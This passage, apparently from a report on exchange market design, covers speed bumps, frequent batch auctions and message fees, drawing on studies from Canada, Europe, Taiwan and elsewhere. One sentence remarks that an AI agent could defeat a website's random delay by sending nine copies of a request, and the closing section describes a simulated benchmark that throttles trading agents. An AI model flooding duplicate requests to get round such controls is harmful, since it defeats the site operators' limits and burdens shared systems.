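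The evidence from Alpha only partly supports the rest of the model. Chen and colleagues found that large orders moved away from Alpha and spreads widened on other exchanges, as predicted, but they did not find the predicted narrowing of spreads on Alpha. Anderson and colleagues found that the main exchanges' share of individuals' trading rose, whereas the model predicts that uninformed investors will move to the delayed exchange. Alpha seems to have drawn individual investors' trades mostly from other exchanges with inverted fees.

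### French options on Eurex

Eurex introduced its delay on 3 June 2019 for options on French and German shares. The exchange holds aggressive orders for one millisecond for German options and three for French options, but does not delay passive orders of any size. The delay is longer for French options because the underlying shares trade on computers near London, farther from Eurex, so market makers need more time to receive the latest share prices and respond.

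*Effet des speed bumps* (Le Moign and Benhami, 2021), a study for the French financial regulator, used trading records for all of 2019. French options suited the study because investors traded them in almost equal amounts on Eurex and Euronext, a rival exchange with no delay. Of the 105 French shares in the data, 63 had options on both exchanges, 17 only on Eurex and 25 only on Euronext.

In the model, prices improve on Eurex and worsen on Euronext, but Le Moign and Benhami found improvements on both. In Le Moign's later analysis of the same year, for options available on both exchanges, quoted spreads on Eurex fell by 8.5% and the quantity on offer at the best prices rose by 17.3%. On Euronext, spreads fell by 7.2% and the quantity rose by 23.7%. A rough indicator of high-frequency trading fell on Eurex and rose on Euronext, so some fast traders probably moved to Euronext, as in the model,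 but without the expected harm to prices there.

Le Moign and Benhami suggest that either the newcomers competed with the fast traders already on Euronext, or firms that had slowed their aggressive orders for Eurex did the same on Euronext. They would have needed records of every order, including those that never led to a trade, to decide between these explanations. Le Moign also suggests that some traders who had arranged large deals outside the order book may have begun to compete inside it. Such deals made up more than half of the trading on both exchanges.

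The Euronext result may also be partly due to something other than the delay. Le Moign and Benhami measured it by comparing options that also traded on Eurex with those that did not. Traders exchanged 5.9 million contracts in the first group but only about 47,000 in the second, where spreads were more than twice as wide. Anything else that helped the options of large French companies in the second half of 2019 would look like an effect of the delay.

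Quoted prices also improved more than the prices investors actually paid. In Le Moign's comparison of all French options on the two exchanges, quoted spreads on Eurex fell by 15.9% relative to Euronext, but effective spreads fell by only 0.6%. For options available only on Eurex, fast trading declined and nothing else changed significantly. Eurex's delay appears to have made market makers more willing to offer good prices, but to have saved investors little.

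Eurex was satisfied enough to extend the delay to all its share options in August 2020 and to all index options by February 2022. Such delays may suit options better than shares because options market makers have many more quotes to update. FESE (2021), the federation of European exchanges, said that the delays could work for options but that share markets had not benefited in the same way.

### How traders adapted

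Institutions that used Alpha often responded by splitting fewer orders across several exchanges. Alpha's market makers can treat a trade on another exchange as a warning, so a broker who needs 800 shares does better to send the whole order to Alpha when Alpha has that many on offer. This does not work for someone who wants more shares than any single exchange has.

Some market makers adapted by using the exemption, but others could not. Le Moign and Benhami report that Alpha wanted to attract slow firms that post offers, meaning firms other than high-frequency traders. But the rule exempts a type of order that the fastest firms can also send, and to get the full benefit, a firm has to notice a trade elsewhere and cancel within about a millisecond.

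Exempting the market maker reduced spending on speed in the laboratory market. *A Model of Strategic High-Frequency Trading and For-Profit Exchanges with Intentional Delays* (Aoyagi, 2021) shows how a delay could instead increase it. The delay protects market makers, so they narrow their spreads, which makes each successful trade against a stale quote more profitable.

Suppose, using invented figures, that news moves a share's value by 10 cents. Without a delay, the market maker's price is 4 cents from the old value, so a raid earns 6 cents. If a faster connection raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, it is worth 0.60 cents per piece of news. With a short delay, the raid might earn 8 cents and the connection might add 8 points, making it worth 0.64 cents. With a long delay, the raid might earn 9 cents and the connection might add 4 points, making it worth 0.36 cents. Demand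 for speed therefore rises at first and then falls as the delay gets longer.

Exchanges sell fast connections, so in Aoyagi's model they choose the delay that earns them the most from those sales. That delay may encourage the spending on speed that it was supposed to discourage. The model has only two fast traders, and the size of the effect in real markets is unknown. But the model gives a reason to be careful when the organisation that sets a speed limit also sells ways to go faster.

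### Sending copies to beat a random delay

Aoyagi assumes that traders don't send duplicate orders to try to get one through sooner. Random delays give them a reason to do so, and Le Moign and Benhami mention duplicates as a drawback.

Suppose an exchange gives each message its own delay, any length between one and three milliseconds being equally likely. A single message waits two milliseconds on average. If a trader sends *k* copies, only the fastest matters. The chance that one copy takes longer than *t* milliseconds is (3 − *t*)/2, and the chance that all of them do is that number raised to the power *k*. Integrating this from one to three shows that the fastest copy waits, on average,

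1 + 2/(*k* + 1) milliseconds.

The table also gives the chance of beating a rival who sends one message at the same moment, which is *k*/(*k* + 1), and the chance of beating a market maker who needs 1.5 milliseconds to cancel.

| Copies sent | Average wait of the fastest (ms) | Chance of beating a rival with one copy | Chance of beating the market maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 50% | 25% |
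| 2 | 1.67 | 67% | 44% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 75% | 58% |
| 9 | 1.20 | 90% | 92% |

The random delay weakens the race for speed. An advantage of eight microseconds, which would decide a race under a fixed delay, raises the chance of beating an otherwise equal rival only from 50% to 50.4%. Sending a second copy of the order raises it to 67%, and copies cost almost nothing if each one cancels itself when the shares have gone. Firms would therefore compete by sending more messages, so a limit meant to reduce the race for speed would make the volume of messages a worse problem.

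Even if a trader sends many copies of an order, none gets through in less than a millisecond, so a market maker who can cancel faster than that remains safe. Slower market makers lose most of their protection. An exchange could prevent this by giving all of a firm's messages the same delay for a short period, or by charging for each message. If a website held each request from an AI agent for a random time, the agent could likewise send nine copies and use the first reply.

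### Alpha's fixed delay

On 17 July 2023, Alpha replaced its random delay with a fixed one, and it now holds non-exempt messages for exactly one millisecond. TSX (2023), a paper from Alpha's owner, explains that the random delay had prevented brokers from timing their orders to reach every exchange at once. Advisor.ca's *TMX plans new Alpha market* reports that the owner did not expect traders to game a fixed delay. Traders, at least, gain nothing by sending duplicate messages when every copy waits equally long.

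The TSX paper compares the volume an order traded after the delay with the volume available when it entered. The share traded rose from 75% to 87% for institutions and from 86% to 91% for individuals. The earlier figure for institutions means that a quarter of the available shares disappeared while their orders waited, which supports Chen and colleagues' account of quote fading. Under the fixed delay, prices moved against passive orders more often after a trade, so part of large investors' gain came from market makers.

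This was also a bundle of changes, though a smaller one. It removed the randomness and halved the average delay from two milliseconds to one, which leaves less time to cancel. The evidence comes from the exchange itself and covers only a few weeks after the switch. The delay was still one millisecond in April 2026, according to Virtu (2026), a trading firm's newsletter. Investment Executive's *New Alpha markets get go ahead* reports that Alpha's owner proposed a fixed ten-millisecond delay for its newer order books and settled on three after objections.

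### A ban at Aquis and two American proposals

In February 2016 Aquis, a European share exchange, banned firms that trade with their own money from sending aggressive orders, rather than just delaying those orders. The firms could still post passive ones. Unlike Alpha's exemption, this rule depended on who was trading, so a fast firm could not escape it by changing its type of order.

Aramian and Comerton-Forde summarise a 2023 study by Qu, who found that the ban narrowed spreads on Aquis by 11%, doubled the quantity on offer at the best European price and cut adverse selection by 16%, without harming other exchanges. Aquis nevertheless lifted the ban in 2023, saying that it had eventually reduced liquidity and lengthened execution times because investors with passive orders had fewer people to trade with. The ban had protected these investors from bad trades but also prevented some harmless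 ones. Aquis's chief executive, Alasdair Haynes, said that clients now cared more about trading quickly than about the risk of trading with a fast firm.

In the United States, the Chicago Stock Exchange proposed a 350-microsecond delay. The plan would have let approved market makers skip the delay when placing or cancelling visible orders, in return for stricter duties to keep offering prices. Chen and colleagues report that the SEC's staff approved the plan on 18 October 2017 and that the commissioners put it on hold eight days later.

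Eurex's delay closely resembled the four-millisecond delay that the SEC rejected at EDGA, an exchange with 1.6% of American share trading. The SEC said that EDGA's owner, Cboe, had not provided enough evidence that the delay would avoid unfair discrimination. It also said that Cboe had not shown that the plan was well enough tailored to its stated purpose of improving displayed prices by reducing adverse selection.

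Cboe could hardly have measured the effects of a delay it had never run. Eurex began with a trial of at least six months on two countries' options, and its trading records made the French study possible. In Canada, the Ontario Securities Commission's *Amendment to Order Processing Delay* (2023) allowed Alpha to switch to a fixed delay on condition that it supply an analysis of the impact. The SEC could have asked EDGA for a similar trial, on a limited set of shares and with an end date, instead of requiring the evidence in advance.

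## Batch auctions: trading at intervals instead of continuously

An exchange with a speed bump still handles messages one at a time, so one of them has to come first. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim call the race for speed a symptom of flawed market design and propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for an interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at one price.

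### Why faster equipment doesn't end the race

Suppose six high-frequency traders have identical equipment and see the same news at the same instant. One of them owns the stale offer at $10.02 from the earlier example and tries to cancel it, while the other five try to buy. The six messages arrive together, but the exchange's computer has to process one first, and which one is random. The owner ends up selling at the stale price five times out of six. With *N* traders, the probability of this is (*N* − 1)/*N*.

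If all six firms buy equipment that is twice as fast, the probability is still five in six. But a firm that keeps its old equipment while the others upgrade will never win, so each has a reason to upgrade again. Traders measured their speed in thousandths of a second around 2010 and in millionths or even billionths by 2021.

The winner in this example knows no more than the losers. Budish and colleagues' argument is about public news like this, where the profit comes entirely from the order in which the exchange handles messages. They estimated that the races over just one pair of investments, futures on the S&P 500 share index and a fund that tracks the same index, were worth about $75 million a year.

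### How an auction takes away the advantage

In a batch auction with a 100-millisecond interval, the sequence in which messages arrive within the interval makes no difference. If the fast trader's buy order arrives 5 microseconds before the market maker's cancellation, the cancellation still almost always removes the offer before the exchange runs the auction.

The lead matters only if the interval ends between the arrivals of the two messages. If messages took no time to travel, the news would have to come in the last 5 microseconds of the interval, which would happen once in 20,000 times. Travel time makes this window earlier but no longer. In general, a lead of *L* in an interval of *T* matters with probability *L*/*T*, or always if *L* is longer than *T*.

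| Interval between auctions | Chance that a 5-microsecond lead matters | Chance that a 3-millisecond lead matters |
|---|---|---|
| None (continuous trading) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 microseconds | 50% | 100% |
| 1 millisecond | 0.5% | 100% |
| 100 milliseconds | 0.005% | 3% |
| 5 seconds | 0.0001% | 0.06% |

The single price also protects the market maker. Suppose the market maker's computer has crashed and never cancels the offer to sell at $10.02. Under continuous trading, the first firm to arrive buys the shares at that price. In an auction, two fast firms that want the same shares have to outbid each other. If one bids $10.05, the other can bid $10.06, and so on until they reach about $10.10 and have no profit left. Because the firms compete on price instead of speed, the market maker receives about $10.10 a share and loses almost nothing.

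### Counting the races in London

Ordinary trading records don't show races because they omit orders that arrive too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, therefore used the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including replies to traders whose orders were too late. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain the messages. The 2.2 billion messages covered 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

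The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel the same offer at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. Across all 350 companies in the study, there were about 71,000 a day, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), a summary of the research. In about 4% of races, the losing message arrived first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

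Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. Six firms had 82% of the race wins and 87% of the race losses. They did about 80% of the taking in races but supplied only 42% of the offers that racers took, which means that much of the money went from other traders to these six.

The average race was worth only about £2. Spread over all trading outside races, the profits came to 0.53 basis points, or £5.30 per £100,000. Since the average effective spread was a little over 3 basis points, Aquilina and colleagues calculate that trading would be 17% cheaper without such races. They estimate the total at stake in the world's share markets at about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

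The frequency of races was measured, but the 17% is a prediction that assumes market makers would pass on the whole saving and their other costs would stay the same. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that half a basis point is too little for ordinary households to worry about when saving for retirement, though it adds up for large investors.

### A laboratory comparison

*Experiments in high-frequency trading* (Aldrich and López Vargas, 2019) compared batch auctions with continuous trading in a laboratory market where participants could pay for a faster connection to the exchange. With batch auctions, participants spent less on speed and did less predatory trading. Trading also cost less, and spreads and the quantities on offer fluctuated less. Temporary shocks had a much larger effect on the continuous market.

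These results favour auctions on every count, but the participants had no second exchange to trade on. *Insights on the Statistics and Market Behavior of Frequent Batch Auctions* (2023) found a similar result with simulated traders, whose behaviour is easier to control, but also found a potential problem with the technical implementation.

### Taiwan gives up its auctions

The best field evidence comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which moved in the opposite direction. The exchange, then the fifteenth largest in the world, used to run auctions all day. Between 2010 and 2014 it cut the interval between auctions in four steps from 25 seconds to 5, and Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the market improved overall. On 23 March 2020 the exchange switched to continuous trading and kept auctions only for the start and end of the day.

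Trading in Taiwanese shares was highly concentrated on this exchange, so researchers didn't have to work out who had moved to a rival, as they had to with Alpha. But the new system started at a bad time, after a sell-off had wiped out $340 billion of market value in two weeks (Taipei Times, 2020). BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time* reports that the main index fell another 3.7% on the first day.

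All Taiwanese shares switched on the same day, so there were none left to compare them with. The exchange also introduced new types of order that day, according to Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024). Previously, traders could send only limit orders, which state the worst price the trader will accept. Now they could also send market orders, which trade at whatever price is available. As with Alpha's relaunch, the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

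*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) controls for the pandemic by pairing each of 100 large Taiwanese companies with a South Korean company of similar size, trading volume and volatility. South Korea also had an early outbreak and a similar public health response. The paper compares November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020, which leaves out the worst of the market turmoil. The results were similar when the months in between were included.

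An auction has no continuous spread, so the paper calculated the spread from the orders left unfilled after each auction. If the highest unfilled bid was 9.99 Taiwan dollars and the lowest unfilled offer was 10.00, the spread was counted as 0.01.

Relative to South Korea, adverse selection rose by 36.4% after the switch, as the theory predicts. The increase would make up about 27% of the new total, close to the share of about 31% that races accounted for in London. The realised spread, which has to cover market makers' other costs and their profit, fell by 10.9%, possibly because market makers could now adjust their holdings at any moment instead of every five seconds. The effective spread, which combines adverse selection and the realised spread, rose by 5.1%.

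The overall rise in costs is less certain than the rise in adverse selection. Before the switch, adverse selection averaged 4.66 basis points and the realised spread 17.73. A 36.4% increase in adverse selection adds 1.7 basis points, but a 10.9% decrease in the realised spread removes 1.9, which would make trading slightly cheaper. Indriawan and colleagues estimated each effect separately on a standardised scale, so the percentages needn't add up exactly, but the net effect is small. In the least-traded third of their companies, they found no change in trading costs.

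Taiwan also taxes share sales at 0.3%, or 0.15% for market makers, which explains why its spreads were much wider than London's. A firm that buys at a stale price and resells presumably pays the tax too, so many small races may not have been worth entering. A market without the tax could gain more from auctions.

There was little sign that slower trading had also made prices less accurate. Only one of four measures of how well prices reflected information improved after the switch, and the other three showed no significant change. The survey of research in *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) includes a 2020 study of the same switch by Riccò and Wang, which also found that spreads had been narrower under the auctions.

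Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) draws the opposite conclusion. The firm, which sued over IEX's delay, makes markets in continuous trading, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison market | South Korea | Hong Kong |
| Periods compared | Three months before and three after, with a gap | A full year before and after |
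| Spread | Effective spread up 5.1% | Narrower, judging by price swings |
| Shares on offer | Down 3.4% at the best price (weak evidence) | More than doubled across the five best prices |
| Volatility | Up 5.4% (daily range) | Down 18% (two-minute movements) |
| Trading volume | Up 5.8% | Up 15% |

Some of the disagreement comes from Citadel Securities' arithmetic. Its 18% figure for two-minute volatility combines a fall of only 5.5% in Taiwan with a 12.5% rise in Hong Kong. For trading volume, the firm subtracts Hong Kong's 80% growth from Taiwan's 95% to get 15%. Dividing 1.95 by 1.80 instead gives an extra increase of about 8%, much closer to the other study's 5.8%.

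Citadel Securities also couldn't directly measure the spread across the whole market, so it used two-minute volatility instead. Its lower estimate of what investors saved, 550 million Taiwan dollars a year, is therefore based on calmer prices. The evidence for an increase in shares on offer is stronger, because there was no similar increase in Hong Kong. Both studies could be right about the number of shares on offer if market makers offered slightly fewer at the best price and many more at worse prices.

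Indriawan and colleagues provide better evidence on trading costs because they matched individual companies and measured spreads. Still, Taiwan's auctions were five seconds apart, fifty times the tenth of a second in the 2015 proposal. Shorter intervals would let market makers adjust their holdings more often, so the proposed design might keep most of the protection at a lower trading cost, but Taiwan never tried that design.

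### Europe's periodic auctions

Several European trading venues run periodic auctions that last a fraction of a second. Aramian and Comerton-Forde point out that these differ from the auctions Budish and colleagues proposed, which would replace continuous trading. The European auctions run alongside it, so a fast trader can still race for stale quotes in the continuous market. Auctions on the largest venue, run by the exchange company Cboe, also don't follow a fixed timetable. Each one starts when a buyer and a seller could trade with each other, and other traders can't see the orders before then.

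Periodic auctions made up about 1.5% of European trading volume in January 2019, according to regulatory figures that Eibelshäuser and Smetak cite, and Cboe had roughly 70% of that.

In 2018 the European Union began to cap dark trading, in which a venue doesn't display orders before they trade. The cap didn't apply to periodic auctions, even though their orders stay hidden until a match is possible. This led to suspicion that some brokers were using the auctions to avoid the cap.

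There is also evidence that traders use the auctions for protection. Ibikunle and Zhang (2021), as described by Eibelshäuser and Smetak, found that auction volume in British shares rose with latency arbitrage, and concluded that slower traders were looking for a safe place to trade. *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* links the auctions to lower adverse selection, but reports that their benefits were much smaller than the harm from the restrictions on dark trading. Traders could have both motives, and the volume figures alone can't separate them.

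### The cost of waiting

An order that arrives at a random moment waits half an interval on average, or 50 milliseconds if auctions run every tenth of a second. Hardly any human investor would notice that delay. Citadel Securities is more concerned about uncertainty, since traders don't know until the auction whether their orders will trade. It also points out that an exchange that ignores arrival times needs another way to divide shares among bids at the same price. If it divides them in proportion to order size, traders have a reason to ask for more than they want.

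Economists who include the drawbacks of waiting in their models still recommend trading at intervals. Eibelshäuser and Smetak report that Fricke and Gerig put the best interval at about half a second, and that Du and Zhu favour a couple of auctions per second.

Jagannathan (2022), in *Tail Expectation and Imperfect Competition in Limit Order Book Markets*, took a sequence of orders from a continuous market and matched them in auctions instead. Auctions one second apart produced nearly the same trades and prices, and auctions one minute apart made crashes much less severe. But traders who knew they were in a one-minute auction would probably have sent different orders, so the effect on real crashes is uncertain.

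### Races at the end of the interval

Traders could still race to get the last order into each auction. But with a 100-millisecond interval, a lead of a few microseconds will rarely help, and a fast trader who beats the market maker may have to bid against others who were just as fast.

This second protection can disappear if auctions are too frequent. In the model in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (Haas, Khapko and Zoican, 2020), very short intervals make it more likely that only one fast trader reaches a given auction after the news. With nobody to outbid, that trader can buy the stale offer at $10.02. If two fast traders are 5 microseconds apart and auctions run every 10 microseconds, they end up in different auctions half the time. Longer intervals or faster traders solve the problem by bringing more competitors into the same auction.

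In an earlier model, *Discrete or continuous trading?* (Haas and Zoican, 2016) found that auctions could also make trading more expensive than in a continuous market. Market makers may not have processed the news when the auction takes place, so their prices can still be stale. They also offer more shares than they would in a continuous market, which gives fast traders more to take. Competition among fast traders lowers costs, and whether auctions raise or lower costs overall depends on the interval between them. The 2020 model is more favourable to auctions, which in that model reduce fast traders' profits from information compared with continuous trading.

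### When some buyers know more than others

Eibelshäuser and Smetak raise a problem unrelated to speed. Budish and colleagues' theory concerns news that everyone can see, but some traders know things that others don't. In a continuous market, a seller who sees somebody buy can raise the price before the next buyer arrives, but in an auction the seller has to set all prices before learning how many buyers there are.

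Suppose a share is worth $10.00 and each buyer's arrival suggests that it is worth two cents more, because the buyer may know something. One or two buyers will come to the next auction, with equal probability. A seller with two shares could ask $10.02 for the first and $10.04 for the second. If one buyer comes, the seller breaks even, getting $10.02 for a share worth $10.02. If two come, the seller also breaks even, because both shares sell at $10.04 and each is then worth $10.04.

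But the seller can do better by asking $10.03 for the first share. If one buyer comes, the seller earns a cent. If two come, both shares still sell at $10.04 and the seller loses nothing.

A rival would do better to stay out than to undercut this price, as it normally would. Suppose it offers one share at $10.02. If one buyer comes, the rival breaks even. If two come, the auction sells the rival's share and the seller's first share at $10.03 each, although each is now worth $10.04, so the rival loses a cent. With no rival undercutting the price, investors pay the markup.

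In Eibelshäuser and Smetak's model, this markup can cost investors more than races do when trading is frequent and private information is common relative to public news. In Taiwan, however, continuous trading raised costs most in the busiest shares, so the markup doesn't seem to have outweighed the benefits of auctions there. To solve the problem, Eibelshäuser and Smetak propose letting traders make their offers depend on how many more buyers than sellers turn up. The seller could then name one price for an auction with one buyer and another for two, and rivals could safely undercut any markup.

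### Why no exchange wants to switch first

Any money that auctions save goes to investors and market makers, while the exchange loses the trading fees that races bring in and much of what it earns from selling speed. Budish, Lee and Shim, whose work both Indriawan and colleagues and Eibelshäuser and Smetak discuss, argue that exchanges therefore have little incentive to adopt auctions, even when doing so would benefit the market as a whole.

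An exchange that switched alone could also lose the fastest firms, and anyone else who wanted to trade immediately, to continuous exchanges. If the auctions succeeded anyway, rivals could copy them, so the first exchange would bear the cost of the experiment and soon lose its advantage. Adding auctions alongside continuous trading is much less risky. In the United States, Cboe got permission in 2021 to run periodic auctions on BYX, one of its smaller exchanges, and planned to keep continuous trading there as well.

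Taiwan's exchange switched from auctions to continuous trading although it had little competition, so fear of losing traders to a rival can't fully explain the change. The exchange said continuous trading would be more efficient and give traders more information before they traded. Trading volume also rose, though Indriawan and colleagues think the increase came mainly from latency arbitrage.

A regulator could remove the first-mover problem by making every exchange switch at once. Indriawan and colleagues advise caution, because they expect batch auctions to reduce adverse selection in other markets but not necessarily total costs. Batch auctions would also require a thorough overhaul of trading systems, as Khapko and Zoican note, whereas a speed bump is easy to add to an existing exchange. A new market, such as one for AI agents, could use auctions from the start.

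## Charges and caps on the number of trading messages

On most exchanges, traders can place, change and cancel as many orders as they like and pay only when they trade. *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) identified 94 of 3,516 trader IDs on the Toronto Stock Exchange as especially busy, and these sent about 82% of all messages. Delays and auctions don't limit the number of messages, and random delays can even increase it by giving traders a reason to send copies of the same order. Some exchanges and regulators have therefore introduced charges for messages.

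### How an order-to-trade ratio works

A firm's order-to-trade ratio is the number of messages it sends about its orders divided by the number of trades it makes. In September 2012 the Oslo Stock Exchange began charging firms 0.05 Norwegian kroner for each message above 70 per executed order in a month, according to Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*.

Suppose a firm sends 1,000,000 messages in a month and 10,000 of its orders are executed, a ratio of 100. The first 700,000 messages are free, and the other 300,000 cost 15,000 kroner, about $2,600 at the time. With *M* messages and *E* executed orders, the fee is 0.05 × (*M* − 70*E*), or zero if that is negative.

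A firm can reduce the fee by sending fewer messages or by trading more. Each extra executed order makes another 70 messages free, which saves 3.5 kroner, so a firm might make tiny trades just to lower its fee. The Oslo exchange prevented this by not counting executed orders worth less than 500 kroner.

### Why charge for orders that never trade

The UK Government Office for Science's *Order to trade ratios and their impact on Italian stock market quality* (2012) describes two different reasons for these charges. Exchanges mostly want to save capacity. They need computers that can handle the busiest moments, and everyone who follows the market has to process the same traffic, but the sender pays for none of this. Deutsche Börse, the German exchange company, complained of "stupid algos" that send pointless messages.

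Regulators worry more about manipulation. In quote stuffing, a trader floods an exchange with orders to slow down rivals. In layering, the trader places fake orders at several prices to suggest demand that doesn't exist, much as prosecutors said Sarao did before the Flash Crash. A monthly ratio may be enough to reduce waste, but it can easily miss manipulation that lasts a few seconds.

Honest traders cancel many orders too. A market maker has to replace its quotes whenever the price moves. If each replacement costs money, it may update less often, lose more on stale quotes and widen its spread to compensate. *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) cites Swedish data in which market makers sent more than 80% of the orders from high-frequency firms. A charge on messages therefore falls largely on the firms that provide the quotes other traders trade against.

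### Three charges introduced in 2012

Norway, Italy and Canada introduced message charges within five months of each other, with different designs.

| | Oslo | Milan | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 September 2012 | 2 April 2012 | 1 April 2012 |
| Free allowance | 70 messages per executed order | 100 orders per trade | None |
| Charge per message | 0.05 kroner | €0.01 to €0.025 | About C$0.00022 |
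| Period | Month | Day | Month |
| Exempt | Orders left unchanged for over a second; changes that improve the price or quantity; orders that trade at once or cancel themselves | Nobody | Registered market makers, in part |

In Oslo, Jørgensen and colleagues compared shares whose ratio had exceeded 50 on at least one day in early 2012 with shares whose ratio had stayed lower. They found no significant difference in how the two groups' spreads, volatility or quantity on offer changed between May and September. Trading conditions in Oslo also didn't worsen compared with those on rival exchanges that traded the same shares.

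Some firms seem to have changed their behaviour. In May, there were 64 cases in which a firm sent more than 50 messages per trade in a particular share. By September the ratio in these cases had fallen by 36% on average, while in all other cases it had risen by 54%. Some of this is probably chance, since an unusually busy month tends to be followed by a more normal one.

The finding that the fee did no harm is also uncertain, because the estimates are imprecise enough to be compatible with a rise of roughly a fifth in the affected shares' effective spreads.

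### Italy's penalty and its tax

Milan's penalty looked mild. A firm with 1,000 trades in a day paid nothing for its first 100,000 orders and €0.01 for each of the next 100,000, which brought it to the daily maximum of €1,000. Further orders were free.

Friederich and Payne matched 51 Italian shares with 51 similar ones from other eurozone countries and compared the two months before the penalty with the two months after. Relative to the foreign shares, the quantity on offer at the best Italian prices fell by about 20%, and the quantity across the five best prices fell by about 30%. Each trade moved the price about 45% more, measured over the next ten trades. Spreads did not change significantly. Small orders therefore cost about the same as before, but large orders became more expensive.

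The small penalty had a surprisingly large effect. According to figures from the Italian regulator, only seven firms had averaged more than 100 orders per trade, and the busiest had averaged 1,947. After the penalty began, the average for the whole market fell to 10 or less, and firms paid almost nothing. Friederich and Payne suspect that the busiest firms feared provoking the regulator into tougher measures. If so, the study's results reflect the threat of those measures as well as the penalty itself.

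*Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?* (Capelle-Blancard, 2015) compared Italian shares with German ones over a longer period and found no meaningful effect on liquidity or volatility. Its findings on spreads agree with Friederich and Payne's. It used daily prices, volumes and spreads, which don't show how many shares were on offer, so its results don't contradict the fall in shares on offer that Friederich and Payne measured. The disagreement over price movements is harder to resolve. Pressure on Italian government debt in the spring of 2012 could have made traders in Italian shares more cautious than traders elsewhere.

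In March 2013 Italy added a tax of 0.02% on the value of orders that computers cancel or change. It applies when cancellations and changes make up more than 60% of a trader's order activity in a share in a single day. On a cancelled order worth €10,000, the tax is €2, or 200 times the basic penalty of €0.01. Market making is exempt. Capelle-Blancard found no meaningful harm from this tax either, but Italy introduced it together with a broader tax on share purchases, so its separate effect is unknown.

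### Canada's charge for every message

Until April 2012, the Canadian market regulator, IIROC, recovered its costs through a fee on trades. It then began to charge for every message as well. The 94 busiest IDs sent an average of about 250,000 messages each per day, which would have cost roughly C$55 per ID.

These traders nevertheless cut their messages by about 31% within a month, and quoted spreads rose by 9%. Malinova and colleagues think uncertainty about the price was partly responsible. IIROC divided its costs according to each firm's share of all messages, so firms learned the price only after the month ended, and they could expect to pay more if others left the market. A fixed price announced in advance would have avoided this problem.

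Large institutions paid more when they traded immediately. Individuals did not pay significantly more for such trades, but they lost more to adverse selection when they left orders waiting on the exchange. This result for individuals is uncertain because, according to Jørgensen and colleagues, a later version of the study found higher costs for them. The 2013 version also compares March with April without a comparison country, although it adjusts for volatility in the United States. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019), another study of the Canadian fee, reports a fall of about 20% in high-frequency traders' messages.

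### Why Oslo may have avoided the damage

Jørgensen and colleagues attribute the different results to Oslo's exemptions. When a share's price rises, a market maker may raise both its offer to buy and its offer to sell. Raising the offer to buy is free because it gives other traders a better price. Raising the offer to sell counts only if the old offer had been there for less than a second. In quiet periods, most of a market maker's messages are therefore free, while a trader who places orders and withdraws them within milliseconds pays for nearly every message.

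Canada instead exempted traders based on their status. High-frequency firms that made markets without being registered as market makers had to pay, and the 94 busiest IDs supplied the waiting order in about 48% of trades. They averaged only about 50 messages per trade, below Oslo's free allowance, so many of them would have paid nothing under Oslo's rule, even without its exemptions.

Milan was also stricter because it calculated the ratio daily. A market maker might send 200 orders per trade on a day full of news and 20 on a quiet one. Quiet days could bring its monthly ratio below 100, but Milan still charged for the busy day, when market makers most need to update their prices.

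Oslo's exemptions are a plausible reason for the different results, but the three charges differ in too many ways to prove it. Oslo's estimates are also too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as Canada's.

### Thresholds that bring extra duties

China and India use message counts to decide which traders to supervise more closely. Under rules that took effect on China's stock exchanges in July 2025, an account counts as high-frequency if it sends at least 300 orders and cancellations in one second or at least 20,000 in one day. The account's owner must then report more about the systems it uses, including where the servers are, and the exchange may charge higher fees. The daily threshold covers much slower traders than the per-second one. Chinese shares trade for about four hours a day, so an account can reach 20,000 messages by sending an average of 1.4 per second.

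India's threshold applies to individual investors who connect their own programs to a broker. The exchanges set it at ten orders per second in 2025, under a framework from the market regulator, SEBI, that gave brokers until April 2026 to comply fully. An investor who wants to exceed the threshold has to register the program with the exchange through the broker.

This kind of threshold lets a busy market maker continue at full speed once it has met the extra requirements. But some traders will stay just below the threshold to avoid the paperwork, so it also works as a soft speed limit. A program that sends nine orders a second can still place more than 200,000 in a trading day of six and a quarter hours.

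### Charging only during bursts

An ordinary message fee is the same in a quiet moment as during a race. Brolley and Zoican have proposed a micro-burst fee, which applies only when messages arrive unusually fast. Aramian and Comerton-Forde describe it as a charge on high-frequency firms that try to take other traders' offers during such a burst.

In the earlier race between the owner of a stale quote and five buyers, each buyer had a one-in-six chance of making $8, so each buyer's message was worth $1.33 on average. If the exchange charges $2 per message during the burst, all five would lose money on average by racing. With only two buyers, each has a one-in-three chance and expects to make $2.67 before the charge, so two would still race. The owner's risk of selling at the stale price falls from five in six to two in three.

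This fee also discourages firms from sending many copies of an order, since each copy costs $2. But the exchange would have to set the fee well, because a $2 fee would deter nobody if $100 were at stake instead of $8. Aramian and Comerton-Forde say that micro-burst fees still need a comprehensive test on real trading data.

### A throttle on simulated trading agents

Some brokers now let AI agents place and cancel orders for their customers. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tests controls on such agents in a simulated exchange. One control is a throttle that applies if an account has placed at least 20 orders in the past 30 minutes and cancelled more than 90% of them. It rejects new orders from the account but still lets it cancel existing ones.

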